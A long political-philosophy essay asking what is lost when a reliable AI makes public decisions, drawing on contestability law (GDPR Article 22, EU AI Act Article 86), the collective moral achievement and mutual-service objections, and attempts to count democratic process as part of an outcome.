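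Much of this reply no longer applies if we assume the AI is reliable. Lazar's other reply, that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, still applies, but it is more about control than understanding. Citizens might have much of what Lazar wants if they knew who had authorised the AI, which rules it followed and how to replace it, even if particular decisions still puzzled them.

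### Being able to contest a decision

The right to appeal a reliable AI's decisions may be worth having even though most appeals would rightly fail. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that procedural limits matter apart from the better decisions they lead to, because they give the governed some power over their rulers in return. An appeal gives people that power only if it can succeed and the AI can't ignore it.

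Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to general regulation of the systems. An AI could provide much of this by reconsidering a case when someone points out a gap in the evidence, and a second AI, built by other people, could hear the appeal. But neither can provide, on its own, a way to challenge the standard they share. If Eldridge thinks the law defines disability too narrowly, he has to go to a court or a legislature.

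Lazar also wants people to be able to resist. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual society whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there can steal, and nobody can publicly break an unjust rule to win others over. Ordinary laws have to be announced, because they work mostly by people choosing to obey, and people remain able to disobey them. Lazar calls these features "accidental virtues" because they come from the law's practical limits, not from anyone's plan. On the irrigation channel, replacing a rule against opening the gate at night with a gate that will not open would lose both virtues.

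Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, replies that law often works like the locked gate. American women could not get credit in their own names until 1974, and they had no rule to break because the option did not exist for them. Jørgensen is surely right that this problem is older than computers, but an AI that enforces its decisions automatically would extend the problem to cases where a clerk might once have chosen not to enforce a rule.

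### Someone who answers for the decision

An AI can give an account of what it did, but nobody can vote it out or call it before an inquiry as they could a minister. Lazar therefore wants a record that leads from each decision back to the people who caused it, and from them to the public that authorised them. If the AI is nearly always right, those people will seldom have a mistake to apologise for, but answering for a decision also includes defending it. A minister who has to defend the refusal of Eldridge's benefits in public takes responsibility for it as something done in the citizens' name, whether or not it was correct. Wanting someone to take responsibility in this way is different from wanting an official one can resent.

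In *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, Schultz (2026) makes a more basic objection to AI judges. Rawls thought a fair society has to treat its members as free, meaning that they can form and revise their own idea of a good life and that their claims count because they make them. Schultz argues that algorithms can't do this because they don't think, so they can't think of anyone as free, and because they treat a person as something predictable. Schultz asks in what sense a court has treated a defendant as free if it refuses him bail because an algorithm gives a 75% chance that he will flee.

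This argument seems to prove too much. Judges predicted who would flee long before they had software, and a woman can predict that her friend will keep his promise without denying that he is free to break it. A written rule can't regard anyone as free either, though the people who adopt it can. The argument works better as a warning against letting a prediction replace the defendant's own claims, for example that his mother is ill and he would never leave her. It also applies less to decisions that don't depend on what someone will choose to do next, such as whether Eldridge is disabled or whether Ruth committed a crime.

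If a human makes the final decision but can give no reason except the algorithm's output, Schultz says, her presence is "merely performative". Nevada's plan for unemployment claims comes close to this. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI reads the hearing transcript and the documents and recommends a ruling. A human referee then signs or revises it, and the department investigates any disagreement. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is hardly long enough for the referee to form an independent view.

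### What the law provides

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express her point of view, and contest the decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 19 policies on solely automated decisions and found a right to human intervention in 12.

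The United Kingdom has since loosened its version. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), British law now permits most such decisions by default, unless they use especially sensitive data. People still have the right to be informed, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. Critics say the new rules encourage token human involvement.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on most of the "high-risk" systems the Act lists, in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask whoever used the system to explain clearly the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision.

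The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to two new dates, the earlier being 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its own date may not have moved. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and may be hard to use before the rules for those systems take effect.

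### The case against a right to a human decision

Huq thinks a general right to a human decision is a mistake. People design AI systems and choose their data, so some human involvement is nearly always present, and the right adds something only if it means that a person looks at the case after the machine has classified it. The most persuasive example in favour of the right is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost a chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it.

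Huq replies that we should consider all of a system's mistakes, including those that human reviewers add. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 claims, 10 of them wrongly, and everyone asks for a review by people who are right 90% of the time. The reviewers correct 9 of the 10 wrong refusals, but they also grant 99 of the 990 claims that the AI rightly refused. Mistakes rise from 10 to 100. Huq calls such additions "undue process". His real example is the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula that the Supreme Court made non-binding in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

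Someone who thinks it far worse to refuse a disabled person than to pay a healthy one might accept 99 undeserved payments so that 9 disabled people are not refused. The reviewers could also listen to each claimant, pass anything new to the AI, and let it decide. Taylor would probably have got her housing that way too. Huq's argument is therefore much stronger against letting people overrule a better decider than against letting claimants speak.

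Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision in place of a right to a human one. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and suggests that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the flaws of human judgement don't show that machines decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a good reason to doubt that a given AI decides better, but the reliable-AI assumption rules out this doubt.

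Huq suspects that the remaining wish for a human being is little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. They may, but people can also get used to not being consulted. In a footnote, he admits that he has no complete answer to the view that a legitimate state must involve people personally in its legal decisions about them, and says only that he does not find it compelling as a general matter. Tribe's view is very close to the one Huq leaves unanswered, though it requires that someone consult Eldridge and does not obviously require that a human being make the final decision.

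## Moral achievement and a people's own decisions

An AI could hear George Eldridge out, give him its real reasons, and let him appeal. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that even if an AI did this for everyone and also made good laws, the citizens would not have an adequate opportunity, as a people, to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection and thinks it gives a new reason to value democracy.

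He directs it at every form of epistocracy, including rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any person or group of people. This is close to the reliable-AI assumption. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to this AI. If he is right, they are objections to the people who would rule, and an objection to epistocracy itself must also apply to rule by the AI.

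### Objections an AI ruler might avoid

Several well-known objections concern some citizens ruling others because they know more. *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (Landa and Pevnick, 2019) describes one standard objection, that people will reasonably disagree about which citizens have the better judgement. If an AI decided instead, the farmers would not have to rank one another. They might still doubt its judgement about justice, as the farmer who accepted all its forecasts did, so the objection would be weaker but would still apply.

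Another objection is that the competent would come mostly from certain parts of society. Suppose the village introduces a voting test, and 20 of the 25 landowners pass it but only 3 of the 15 tenants do. The tenants' share of the votes falls from 37.5% to 13%. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* rejects both the complaint that this is unfair in itself and the complaint that it would harm people who are already disadvantaged. Even someone who accepts these complaints has little reason to raise them against an AI. Nobody votes when an AI decides, so no group is overrepresented among voters, and an AI that neglected the tenants would not be reliable by a moral standard.

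Ingham and Wiens generalise the worry in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that choosing voters for their observed competence will often produce a biased electorate. For instance, the farmers who pass the test may all have studied the same manual, which overstates how much water the lower field can hold. Each knows more than the average farmer, but they share a mistake and nobody is left to outvote them. People who picked an AI ruler for its test scores could run into the same problem, even though an AI is not an electorate, but the reliable-AI assumption rules this out.

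*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* objects that taking the vote away from people judged incompetent would devalue those people and so spoil public discussion. An AI that rules everyone doesn't single anyone out in this way, though the farmers may have less reason to hold discussions under its rule.

Other objections are harder to answer. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks whether experts or the public should decide which values AI systems follow, and distinguishes two kinds of reason for not leaving it to experts. The instrumental kind is that experts might choose values that make inequality worse. The other is that they might be imposing values on people or dominating them. Assuming that an AI is reliable removes only the instrumental kind, and it may strengthen another objection. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future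 of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that people would defer blindly to a judgement they considered superintelligent, because nobody would seem qualified to resist it.

So other objections remain besides the one from achievement. But the achievement objection applies whether or not the AI is an agent, unlike the objection from domination, and even if nobody controls the AI, unlike the objection from hierarchy.

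### Ending an unjust law

Donahue is concerned with peoples rather than individuals. Under an AI government, a farmer could still build an excellent moral record by nursing her father through an illness or forgiving a neighbour's debt, but she can't repeal a law by herself.

Every year the 25 landowners vote to keep the law allowing evictions without a reason, and the 15 tenants vote against it. Suppose the tenants spend several winters describing at the meetings what it is like to live under this law. A few owners go and look at the leaking barn that nobody had dared to mention. Eventually six owners vote with the tenants, and the village repeals the law by 21 votes to 19. A second village has the same law until an AI takes over the government and repeals it overnight.

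The tenants in both villages are now equally safe, but only the people of the first can say that they ended the evictions. For this to count as their moral achievement, it seems that they must have decided on the repeal themselves, through a procedure open to all of them. It should also have been difficult, as it was here, because the owners had to give up a power they found useful. Enough of the villagers must also have acted for roughly the right reasons. If the six owners had changed sides only because they were about to replace their tenants with machinery, the village would have got rid of an unjust law by luck.

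The achievement might belong to the whole village and not just to the 21 people who voted for repeal, although it is controversial whether groups can deserve praise at all. People often feel ashamed of a war their country fought, even if they opposed it, and pride could work the same way. The 19 who voted against repeal also had a part in the achievement if they argued honestly and then obeyed the new law.

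The AI's repeal fails the first condition because the villagers did not decide. Repeal by a panel of three human experts would fail it too, or would at most be the experts' achievement. Plural voting is a milder form of epistocracy. If everyone had a vote and educated farmers had two, the villagers could still argue about the evictions and end them together. So Donahue's claim that no form of epistocracy provides adequate opportunity for collective achievement is harder to believe of plural voting than of rule by an AI.

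An AI could advise the owners without taking away the achievement. It might tell them how many tenants keep quiet for fear of eviction, and the owners might think this over and change their minds. But if they repealed the law only because the AI is always right, they would have done the right thing without seeing why it was right.

The farmers could also vote to hand the government to the AI, knowing that it would protect the tenants. The vote might be a real moral achievement, perhaps their greatest. But it could also be the last, since people add to a record of achievement over time, and the farmers' grandchildren would have no part in making the laws they lived under.

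### Serving one another

Kapelner (2021), in *Ruling together*, also thinks that people lose something if they merely live side by side under just laws. In his view, democracy lets citizens use their agency for one another's good by ruling justly together, and this creates a relationship of mutual service that is valuable in its own right. He thinks arguments from equality and from autonomy cannot justify a strong enough commitment to democracy.

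People in a modern society depend heavily on one another, which makes them vulnerable. A tenant's home, wages and safety depend on rules that other people could change. Kapelner thinks their dependence on one another becomes less precarious if those people make the rules partly for her sake and she helps make rules for theirs. This requires them to be co-authors of the basic rules they live under. An AI could give the tenant the same rules, but her neighbours would not have made them for her.

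But someone who really wanted to serve the tenant would surely want her to have the best protection available. A man who insists on treating his neighbour's broken leg himself when there is a surgeon next door serves his neighbour badly. So the farmers might serve the tenants best by asking the AI to write the tenancy law.

But the man who fetches the surgeon is still helping, and he can go on visiting his neighbour afterwards. Likewise, the farmers can use the AI's draft and still serve the tenants, provided that they consider what it would do for the tenants and adopt it for that reason. Permanently handing over all lawmaking would be one act of service, but it would end this way of serving one another. This would be a loss even if the tenants had good reason to accept it. Kapelner accepts that emergencies can outweigh the value of democracy. He also sets aside the question of political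 authority, so he can allow that people might have a duty to obey an AI government even if it deprived them of mutual service.

More of ordinary politics counts as service than as achievement. When the farmers renew a good law that nobody opposes, it is hardly an achievement, but they may be looking after one another. An honest attempt to help that fails might also count as service, though it achieves little. Neither account implies that every vote has this value. The owners were not serving their tenants in the years when they voted to keep the evictions.

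### The people who have to wait

Suppose the first village took eight years to repeal the law, and one family lost its home each year. The AI would have spared all eight families. The owners got the chance to become better people while the tenants bore the harm. A tenant could reasonably ask why she should risk her home so that her landlord can learn on his own that he shouldn't evict her.

Actual victims of injustice have waited longer. Swiss men rejected women's right to vote in national elections by about two to one in 1959, and accepted it by a similar margin only in 1971. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept women out of cantonal votes until Switzerland's highest court overruled them in 1990. The court took away the men's opportunity to end this injustice themselves, but that was hardly a reason to make the women keep waiting.

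The best reply is that a people can have an adequate opportunity for moral achievement without having every injustice left to them to correct. An AI could stop the most serious injustices at once and leave the people enough other decisions to build a moral record. It could also stop the harm without doing everything else that justice requires. If the AI suspended evictions tonight, the eight families would keep their homes, but the village would still have to decide whether to repeal the law, how to compensate families it had already evicted, and whether to apologise to them. The owners would find it easier to repeal a law they could no longer use, so the repeal would be less of an achievement, but any apology would still have to come from them.

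If Estlund's comparison with paternalism also holds for a whole village, the farmers might lose the right to decide about evictions, where they have decided badly, but keep the right to decide about everything else.

The tenants might also want to win the repeal themselves. They belong to the village too, and they may be proudest of their eight years of speaking up at meetings. This gives them a reason to refuse the AI's help, but it doesn't give the owners a reason to refuse it for them. The tenants could decide by secret ballot whether the AI should suspend evictions. The ballot would have to be secret because tenants who are afraid to mention a leaking barn would not openly ask for protection from their landlords.

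Even so, if the AI leaves an injustice for the village to correct, somebody suffers it in the meantime. If the AI corrects all the serious injustices, the village may be left with only fairly small achievements.

But moral achievements do not have to begin with a wrong. In a dry summer, the farmers might send some of their water to a neighbouring valley that has no right to it, and accept smaller harvests. If justice permits them either to send the water or to keep it, the AI cannot be better than they are at finding the just answer, and nobody can complain that the farmers took too long to be generous. The case for leaving a decision to the people is strongest here, because nobody has to suffer a wrong for them to have this opportunity.

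### What the AI could decide

Most of what a government does gives its citizens little chance of moral achievement. An AI could forecast the water, time the gates, calculate taxes and check whether a bridge is safe. As far as this argument goes, it could also apply the law to individual cases. A people may achieve something morally by deciding how generously to define disability, but not by deciding whether Eldridge meets the legal definition. The AI could also step in quickly against serious injustice, at least when the victims want it to.

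The people would decide the larger moral questions themselves, such as what they owe the poorest among them, how to make amends for past wrongs, and what to give to outsiders. Kapelner would also leave them the other basic rules of social cooperation, even when nobody disputes those rules. An AI could still advise on all of these matters. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* similarly argues that AI systems that work out a public's collective judgement can help people understand what they think, but that treating the results as binding would be "profoundly disempowering".

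Donahue says his objection can guide the use of digital technology in politics however good the technology becomes at finding correct decisions. That makes sense, because greater accuracy doesn't make an AI's decisions any more the people's own. But it does mean that more is lost when the people keep the opportunity to decide for themselves. If an AI could prevent eight evictions, eight families lose their homes when the village keeps the decision. If it could prevent eighty, the village needs a much better reason to keep the decision. The argument also includes no standard for how many decisions are enough, so two people who accept it could disagree about almost any particular law.

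### Part of the process or a product of it

The villagers who ended the evictions may trust one another more and deal better with the next injustice. An AI might produce these effects in some other way, but the achievement consists in the villagers ending the law themselves. Nozick's result machine could bring about the repeal, but it could not make the villagers the ones who decided on it. Achievement is therefore a non-instrumental value of the process, though it depends on the result, since abolishing a good law is nothing to be proud of. Kapelner's mutual service is also non-instrumental, because citizens serve one another in the act of ruling together.

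The right to vote, on the other hand, is partly a means, because it gives people a chance to achieve something. An AI might give them that chance too. Suppose it governs the village, counts the villagers' achievements among the good things in their lives, and hands a few suitable moral problems back to them each year. It does not rig the votes, and it steps in only to prevent a disaster. The villagers' handling of these problems could be a real achievement, just as a swimmer really crosses a lake even if a rescue boat follows her.

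Many people would still dislike being given moral problems in this way, much as adults would dislike being set homework. They would complain that the AI chose which decisions they got to make. The achievement objection does not explain that complaint if the AI gives them enough decisions that matter.

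## Counting the process as part of the outcome

If an AI counts the villagers' moral achievements among the good things in their lives, the outcome it aims at includes part of the process. Amartya Sen shows how to do this in general in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), where he argues that people's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. His example is a guest at a garden party who has noticed the most comfortable chair. She is delighted if the host leads her to it, but if she has to find her own seat, she takes a harder chair because she doesn't want to be the person who rushed for the best one.

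Sen describes a guest who would gladly accept the most comfortable chair from the host but would not grab it herself. Her preferences seem inconsistent if we consider only where she sits. Sen calls the end state alone, such as who sits in which chair, the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome also includes how everyone came to sit there. Accepting the good chair and grabbing it lead to the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes, so the guest can consistently prefer a hard chair to grabbing the good one, but prefer the good one if the host offers it. Similarly, someone who prefers a village that voted on its schedule to one whose AI produced an identical schedule can say that the first village's comprehensive outcome was better.

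### Turning a moral view into a ranking

A consequentialist thinks an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Consequentializing means restating another moral view in this form by including whatever matters on that view in the outcomes. If the view forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise makes any outcome that includes it worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be true if someone performed it, not just what the act causes.

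Douglas Portmore consequentializes because he finds one consequentialist idea too attractive to give up, namely that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome one has most reason to prefer. On this view, utilitarianism's mistake is to rank outcomes only by pleasure and pain, and a better ranking would fix it. The Daily Nous guest post *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* attributes the attraction to the order of the steps, in which morality first ranks the worlds people could bring about and then directs them to the highest.

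James Dreier has a different motive, according to *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011). He wants to free defenders of ordinary morality from the stigma of seeming to believe that people should sometimes do less good than they could, which sounds paradoxical. He thinks that if a moral theory and its consequentialist counterpart agree about every act in every possible case, they differ no more than 100 degrees Celsius differs from 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Someone who thinks a town should make its own decisions, even though an AI would make better ones, faces the same problem as defenders of ordinary morality. If the town's deciding is part of the outcome, she can say that the outcome as a whole is better when the town decides.

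### How much the process has to be worth

The simplest way to include the process is to add a term for it:

V(x, p) = u(x) + w(p)

Here x is the result and p is the process. The value of the result is u, the value of the process is w, and V is the value of the two together.

Suppose a riverside town needs a flood plan. The town would choose a plan that scores 80, and an AI would choose one that scores 90. These scores already include side effects, such as what the townspeople learn by arguing about drains. To avoid counting those twice, let w be only the value that someone's deciding has in itself. We then compare 80 + w(town) with 90 + w(AI). If w(AI) is zero, the town should decide only if w(town) is more than 10.

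If the town's deciding is worth 15, the town wins by 95 to 90. A better AI whose plan scored 97 would win by 97 to 95, even though the town's deciding would still be worth 15. If the town's deciding is worth only 1, it affects the result only when the two plans score almost the same. An instrumentalist can use the same formula with w set to zero, so his disagreement with the proceduralist is about the value of w.

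The formula can also handle uncertainty. Seth Lazar, who argued that the public is owed explanations, consequentializes his own moral theory because doing so lets him apply decision theory when he doesn't know what will happen. Suppose the AI's plan will score 100 if its rainfall forecast is right and 70 if it is wrong, with even chances of each. The plan is worth 85 on average, so the town's deciding needs to be worth only a little more than 5.

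But someone who already believes that the town should decide can easily cheat by setting w at 11 and declaring the town's outcome better. They can even do this mechanically for a whole theory, by ranking the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every act it forbids. The resulting numbers only restate the theory's verdicts, so they give no reason to accept them.

Portmore avoids this by asking separately what people ought to do and what they ought to prefer, then revising both sets of judgements until they fit together. Someone might first believe that the town must decide whatever the outcome, then admit that she ought to prefer an AI's plan if the town's plan would drown a hundred people. She would have to revise one of these judgements.

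### When the result changes what the process is worth

If we add w to u, we assume that the town's deciding is worth the same whatever the town decides. If w is 15, the town should choose its own plan scoring 80 over the AI's scoring 90, and its own plan scoring 30 over the AI's scoring 40. But a plan that scores 30 may leave half the cellars under water, and the townspeople might see no value in having voted for it.

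Worse, the town might knowingly choose a plan that protects the expensive houses by flooding the poorest street. Having chosen this seems to make it worse than if the same plan had come from an AI. So the process might add value to one result, add nothing to another, and take value away from a third:

| Plan | Value of the result | Total if the town decides | Total if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
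| Good | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Wasteful | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Cruel | 20 | 10 | 20 |

No single value for the town's deciding fits all three rows, because the rows require 15, 0 and −10. The formula has to become V(x, p) = u(x) + w(p, x), where the value of the process, w, also depends on the result, x.

Changing the scale would not restore the simple sum. On any scale, a separate term for the process has to favour the same process whatever the plan, but in the table the town's deciding makes the good plan better and the cruel plan worse. A change of scale would work if the town's deciding always raised a plan's value by a fifth, because taking logarithms would turn that multiplication into an addition.

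According to the 2007 article *Valuing Processes*, the value of a process can depend on its results and still be non-instrumental. The 15 points in the top row illustrate this. The town gets them only if the plan is good, but they are not a reward for producing a good plan, because the AI doesn't get them even if it produces the same plan. Korsgaard's mink coat also had this kind of value.

Under the dependent formula, the town should still choose its own good plan over the AI's slightly better one, by 95 to 90. If the town would choose the wasteful plan at 30 and the AI would choose one at 40, the AI should decide. Judging how much self-government is worth in a particular case therefore requires knowing roughly what the town would do with it.

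Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), kept one kind of value separate from the value of results. His formula for the decision value of an act has three terms:

DV(A) = W<sub>c</sub> × CEU(A) + W<sub>e</sub> × EEU(A) + W<sub>s</sub> × SU(A)

CEU is the expected value of what the act would cause, EEU is the expected value of what the act is evidence for, and SU is the act's symbolic utility, the value it gets from what it stands for. The W terms are the weights a person gives to each. A town that makes its own flood plan might see the act as standing for its being in charge of itself. Symbolic utility is much broader than Scanlon's symbolic value.

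If the townspeople give causal value a weight of 0.8 and symbolic utility a weight of 0.2, and ignore evidence, the AI's 10-point lead is worth 8. To outweigh it, planning for themselves must score more than 40 points higher on symbolic utility. Nozick kept symbolic utility separate from the ordinary value of outcomes, partly because it need not follow the usual rules for probabilities. A vote against a candidate who is sure to win can symbolize resistance as fully as a vote that might succeed. But an act can also symbolize something it doesn't help bring about, and a town that keeps its planning meetings purely as a symbol may have very little control over what happens.

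### Rigging one vote to protect five

Six towns are about to vote on their flood plans. Hana, who counts the votes in one of them, learns that a group of contractors will falsify the count in the other five. They will leave those counts alone if her town adopts the plan they want, but her town is about to reject it, and she can get it adopted only by falsifying her own count. The towns will end up with equally good plans whichever way the votes go, nobody will find out about any fraud, and she has no other way to stop the contractors. May she falsify the count?

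If each fair vote is worth 15, falsifying the count loses 15, while refusing loses five fair votes, worth 75. A neutral ranking of outcomes, one that is the same for everybody, therefore puts falsifying the count above refusing. Nozick called this structure a "utilitarianism of rights", which replaces the aim of maximising happiness with that of minimising violations of rights. Making each fair vote more valuable doesn't change the ranking, because if each were worth 1,000, falsifying the count would lose 1,000 and refusing would lose 5,000.

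Many proceduralists would say Hana must not do it. The voters in her town are entitled to an honest count, even though contractors are threatening other people's votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler case in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, yet most people think Abe should keep his.

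Consequentializers usually respond with an agent-relative ranking, which depends on who is acting. Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his and the others break theirs. Dreier defends the general idea by pointing out that parents can fittingly prefer their own children's safety to that of other people's children. Hana's ranking might assign a badness of 100 to falsifying the count herself and 15 to each count the contractors falsify. She should then refuse, because the contractors' five falsified counts total only 75. For a citizen of another country, one falsified count is still better than five.

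With these numbers, though, she should give in if the contractors threaten seven towns, since 7 × 15 is 105. Someone who thinks she must never falsify a count needs a higher figure. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how an absolute ban on lying becomes the claim that each person should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. But then even a one-in-a-million chance of falsifying a count would outweigh any finite benefit.

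Suppose instead that Hana herself planted software yesterday that will falsify five counts tomorrow, and that she can disable it only by falsifying a different count today. All six violations would be hers, so a ranking that gives extra weight to her own wrongdoing would favour falsifying today's count to prevent the other five. To forbid this, the ranking has to depend on the time as well as the person, and give most weight to what she does now.

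This affects what someone would ask of an AI, because two AIs that could both be described as valuing fair elections would act differently in Hana's position. One that tried to maximise the number of fair votes in the country would falsify the count, while one that gave overriding importance to not falsifying any count itself would refuse and let the contractors falsify five.

Dreier (1993) argues in *Structures of normative theories* that the difference between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. Hana's case supports him, because counting fair votes as part of the outcome did not settle what she should do. That depended on whether everyone had to use the same ranking.

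An agent-relative ranking may give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Consequentialism, Agent-Relativity, and Moral Side-Constraints* objects that a killing's special disvalue for the killer might explain his squeamishness, but not why killing wrongs the victim. Likewise, Hana's wish to keep her hands clean doesn't explain what she owes the voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the consequentializer a reply. Perhaps the agent ought to prefer not to harm the victim because the victim is owed respect, and that preference makes harming him wrong. The reply shows that the ranking is compatible with the voters' claim. But it explains the wrong mostly by that claim, so a proceduralist could reasonably ask why she needs the ranking as an intermediate step.

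### What one ranking cannot do

Brown denies that every moral theory can be consequentialized. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right if and only if its outcome is among the highest available. He proves that a theory has this form only if it meets three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: people who face the same possible outcomes ought to choose the same ones.
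- No moral dilemmas: at least one of the available acts is always right.
- Dominance: if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one stays wrong whenever the right one is also available.

A ban on falsifying counts fails the condition of neutrality. Suppose that either Hana or her colleague Omar will falsify a count. If each of them must avoid being the one who does it, Hana ought to choose the outcome in which Omar does it, and Omar ought to choose the outcome in which Hana does. Brown considers the reply that they have a single aim, as two runners both aim to win the race. He rejects it because nobody has to choose between an outcome from Hana's position and an outcome from Omar's, so nothing settles how the two compare. Many rankings would fit their duties equally well, and Brown's definition requires exactly one. This argument depends heavily on how one defines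 consequentialism, and a proceduralist who only wants to know whether Hana may falsify the count needn't mind if their own view doesn't qualify as consequentialist.

The condition about dilemmas excludes theories on which every option can be wrong. Suppose a flood has stranded 40 voters. Holding the election on time would shut them out, and postponing it would shut out 10 others who are about to leave for work abroad. If depriving anyone of a vote is always wrong, both of the returning officer's options are wrong. A consequentialist ranking can't reproduce that verdict, because it always has a top option, and choosing that option is right. Brown thinks this counts in consequentialism's favour, because he finds moral dilemmas implausible.

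Dominance matters most once better AIs arrive. Brown uses a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that any alternative would. Suppose a town may choose any plan at least 80% as good as the best available. Its own plan scores 80, the county engineers' plan scores 100, and a plan from a catalogue scores 60. The cut-off is 80, so the town may choose its own plan or the engineers'. If an AI's plan that scores 120 replaces the catalogue plan, the cut-off rises to 96, and the town may still choose the engineers' plan but not its own.

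No fixed ranking allows this. If the town's plan ranks equal to the engineers' plan, ruling out one means ruling out both. If it ranks lower, the town should never have been free to choose it when the engineers' plan was available. For someone who thinks self-rule loses its value when an outsider would do much better, the value of the town deciding for itself depends on options nobody takes. They may therefore be unable to express their view by counting the town's deciding as a part of the outcome with a fixed value.

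*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) goes further than Brown and argues that even standard versions of Aristotelian and Kantian ethics resist the method. Brown draws the fairly positive conclusion that consequentialism is a substantial claim if some theories are incompatible with it. He also thinks its opponents can escape Dreier's stigma more directly. They can deny that there is any one thing everybody ought to maximise, rather than say that people should sometimes do less than the best.

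### What matters and how it matters

A proceduralist whose view doesn't fit into a ranking of outcomes still needs a precise way to state it. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by a list of the properties that matter in each situation and a rule for which sets of properties outweigh which others. They show that this method can represent a very large class of theories, including many that a ranking of outcomes cannot.

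In the case of the stranded voters, two people can agree about what matters but disagree about how it matters. Both care only about whom the officer would deprive of a vote. One of them weighs violations by number, so he would postpone the election and shut out 10 people instead of 40. The other accepts only options with no violations, so she thinks both options are wrong. Telling them to include the right to vote in the outcome would not settle their disagreement, since they already agree on that.

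Hana's case also involves a disagreement about what matters. Dietrich and List analyse a similar example by Bernard Williams, in which an army captain is about to kill ten prisoners and offers to spare nine if a passer-by called Jim kills one. Jim should accept if only the number of deaths matters, but he should refuse if it also matters whether the person choosing does the killing and this outweighs everything else. This second consideration depends on who is choosing, whereas the number of deaths is a feature of the option itself.

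They use one of Sen's examples to show why more detailed descriptions of the options are not a complete solution. A polite dinner guest doesn't take the biggest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one. If the large slice has gone, she may take only the small one. So no ranking of the slices can represent her manners, because the medium slice would have to rank both equal to the small one and below it. If the description of each slice included all the others on the plate, a ranking would always exist, but only because no option would ever appear in two situations, and the ranking would be a long list of what she may take and when.

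This limits how much Sen's method can explain. The guest at the garden party has an understandable reason to distinguish grabbing a chair from accepting it, so including that difference in the outcome tells us something about her, whereas including every detail of every situation would tell us nothing. Whether a town decided for itself seems more like how the guest got her chair than like the complete contents of the cake plate, but people who think it matters still have to explain why.

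### How large w is, and whether it is a value at all

The method doesn't show whether the town's deciding is worth 2, 15 or 50 points. One could ask the townspeople how much worse a plan they would accept to choose it themselves. An answer of 12 points would show how much they want to choose, but perhaps not what their choosing is worth. Even if the total is higher when the town decides, it matters who bears the loss, as it did with the tenants who waited eight years for the repeal.

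The value of people deciding for themselves may not be an exact number. Suppose the townspeople can't say whether deciding for themselves is worth more or less than the AI's 10-point lead. If the two were exactly equal, improving the AI's plan by one point would settle the matter. If it doesn't, the value of deciding is probably imprecise, and perhaps all anyone can say is that it lies between 5 and 20 points. The town should then decide for itself when the AI's lead is less than 5 and leave the decision to the AI when the lead is more than 20. Neither choice is clearly better when the lead is between 5 and 20.

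The townspeople still have to build something before the river rises. Sen says the act of choosing also matters because people may have to choose before they have finished judging. It may be enough to pick an option that no other option beats. Brown gives the example of a man who promises to show a friend one of the most impressive sights in Britain. He keeps his promise by taking her to Salisbury Cathedral, as long as no other sight is more impressive, even if nobody can say how the cathedral compares with Stonehenge. By that standard, the townspeople would not be making a mistake if they kept the decision or if they gave it to the AI.

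A more basic doubt is whether a claim to take part in a decision is something to produce more of. If each fair vote adds 15 to the world's value, the town has a reason to split its flood plan into ten votes, for a total of 150. It seems odd that avoiding this conclusion should require arguing that extra votes add less and less, or that only important ones count. People who make a promise ought to keep it, but that doesn't give them a reason to make more promises. A claim to be included may work the same way. Residents have a claim to take part in a decision that will bind them, but no claim that the town should make more such decisions.

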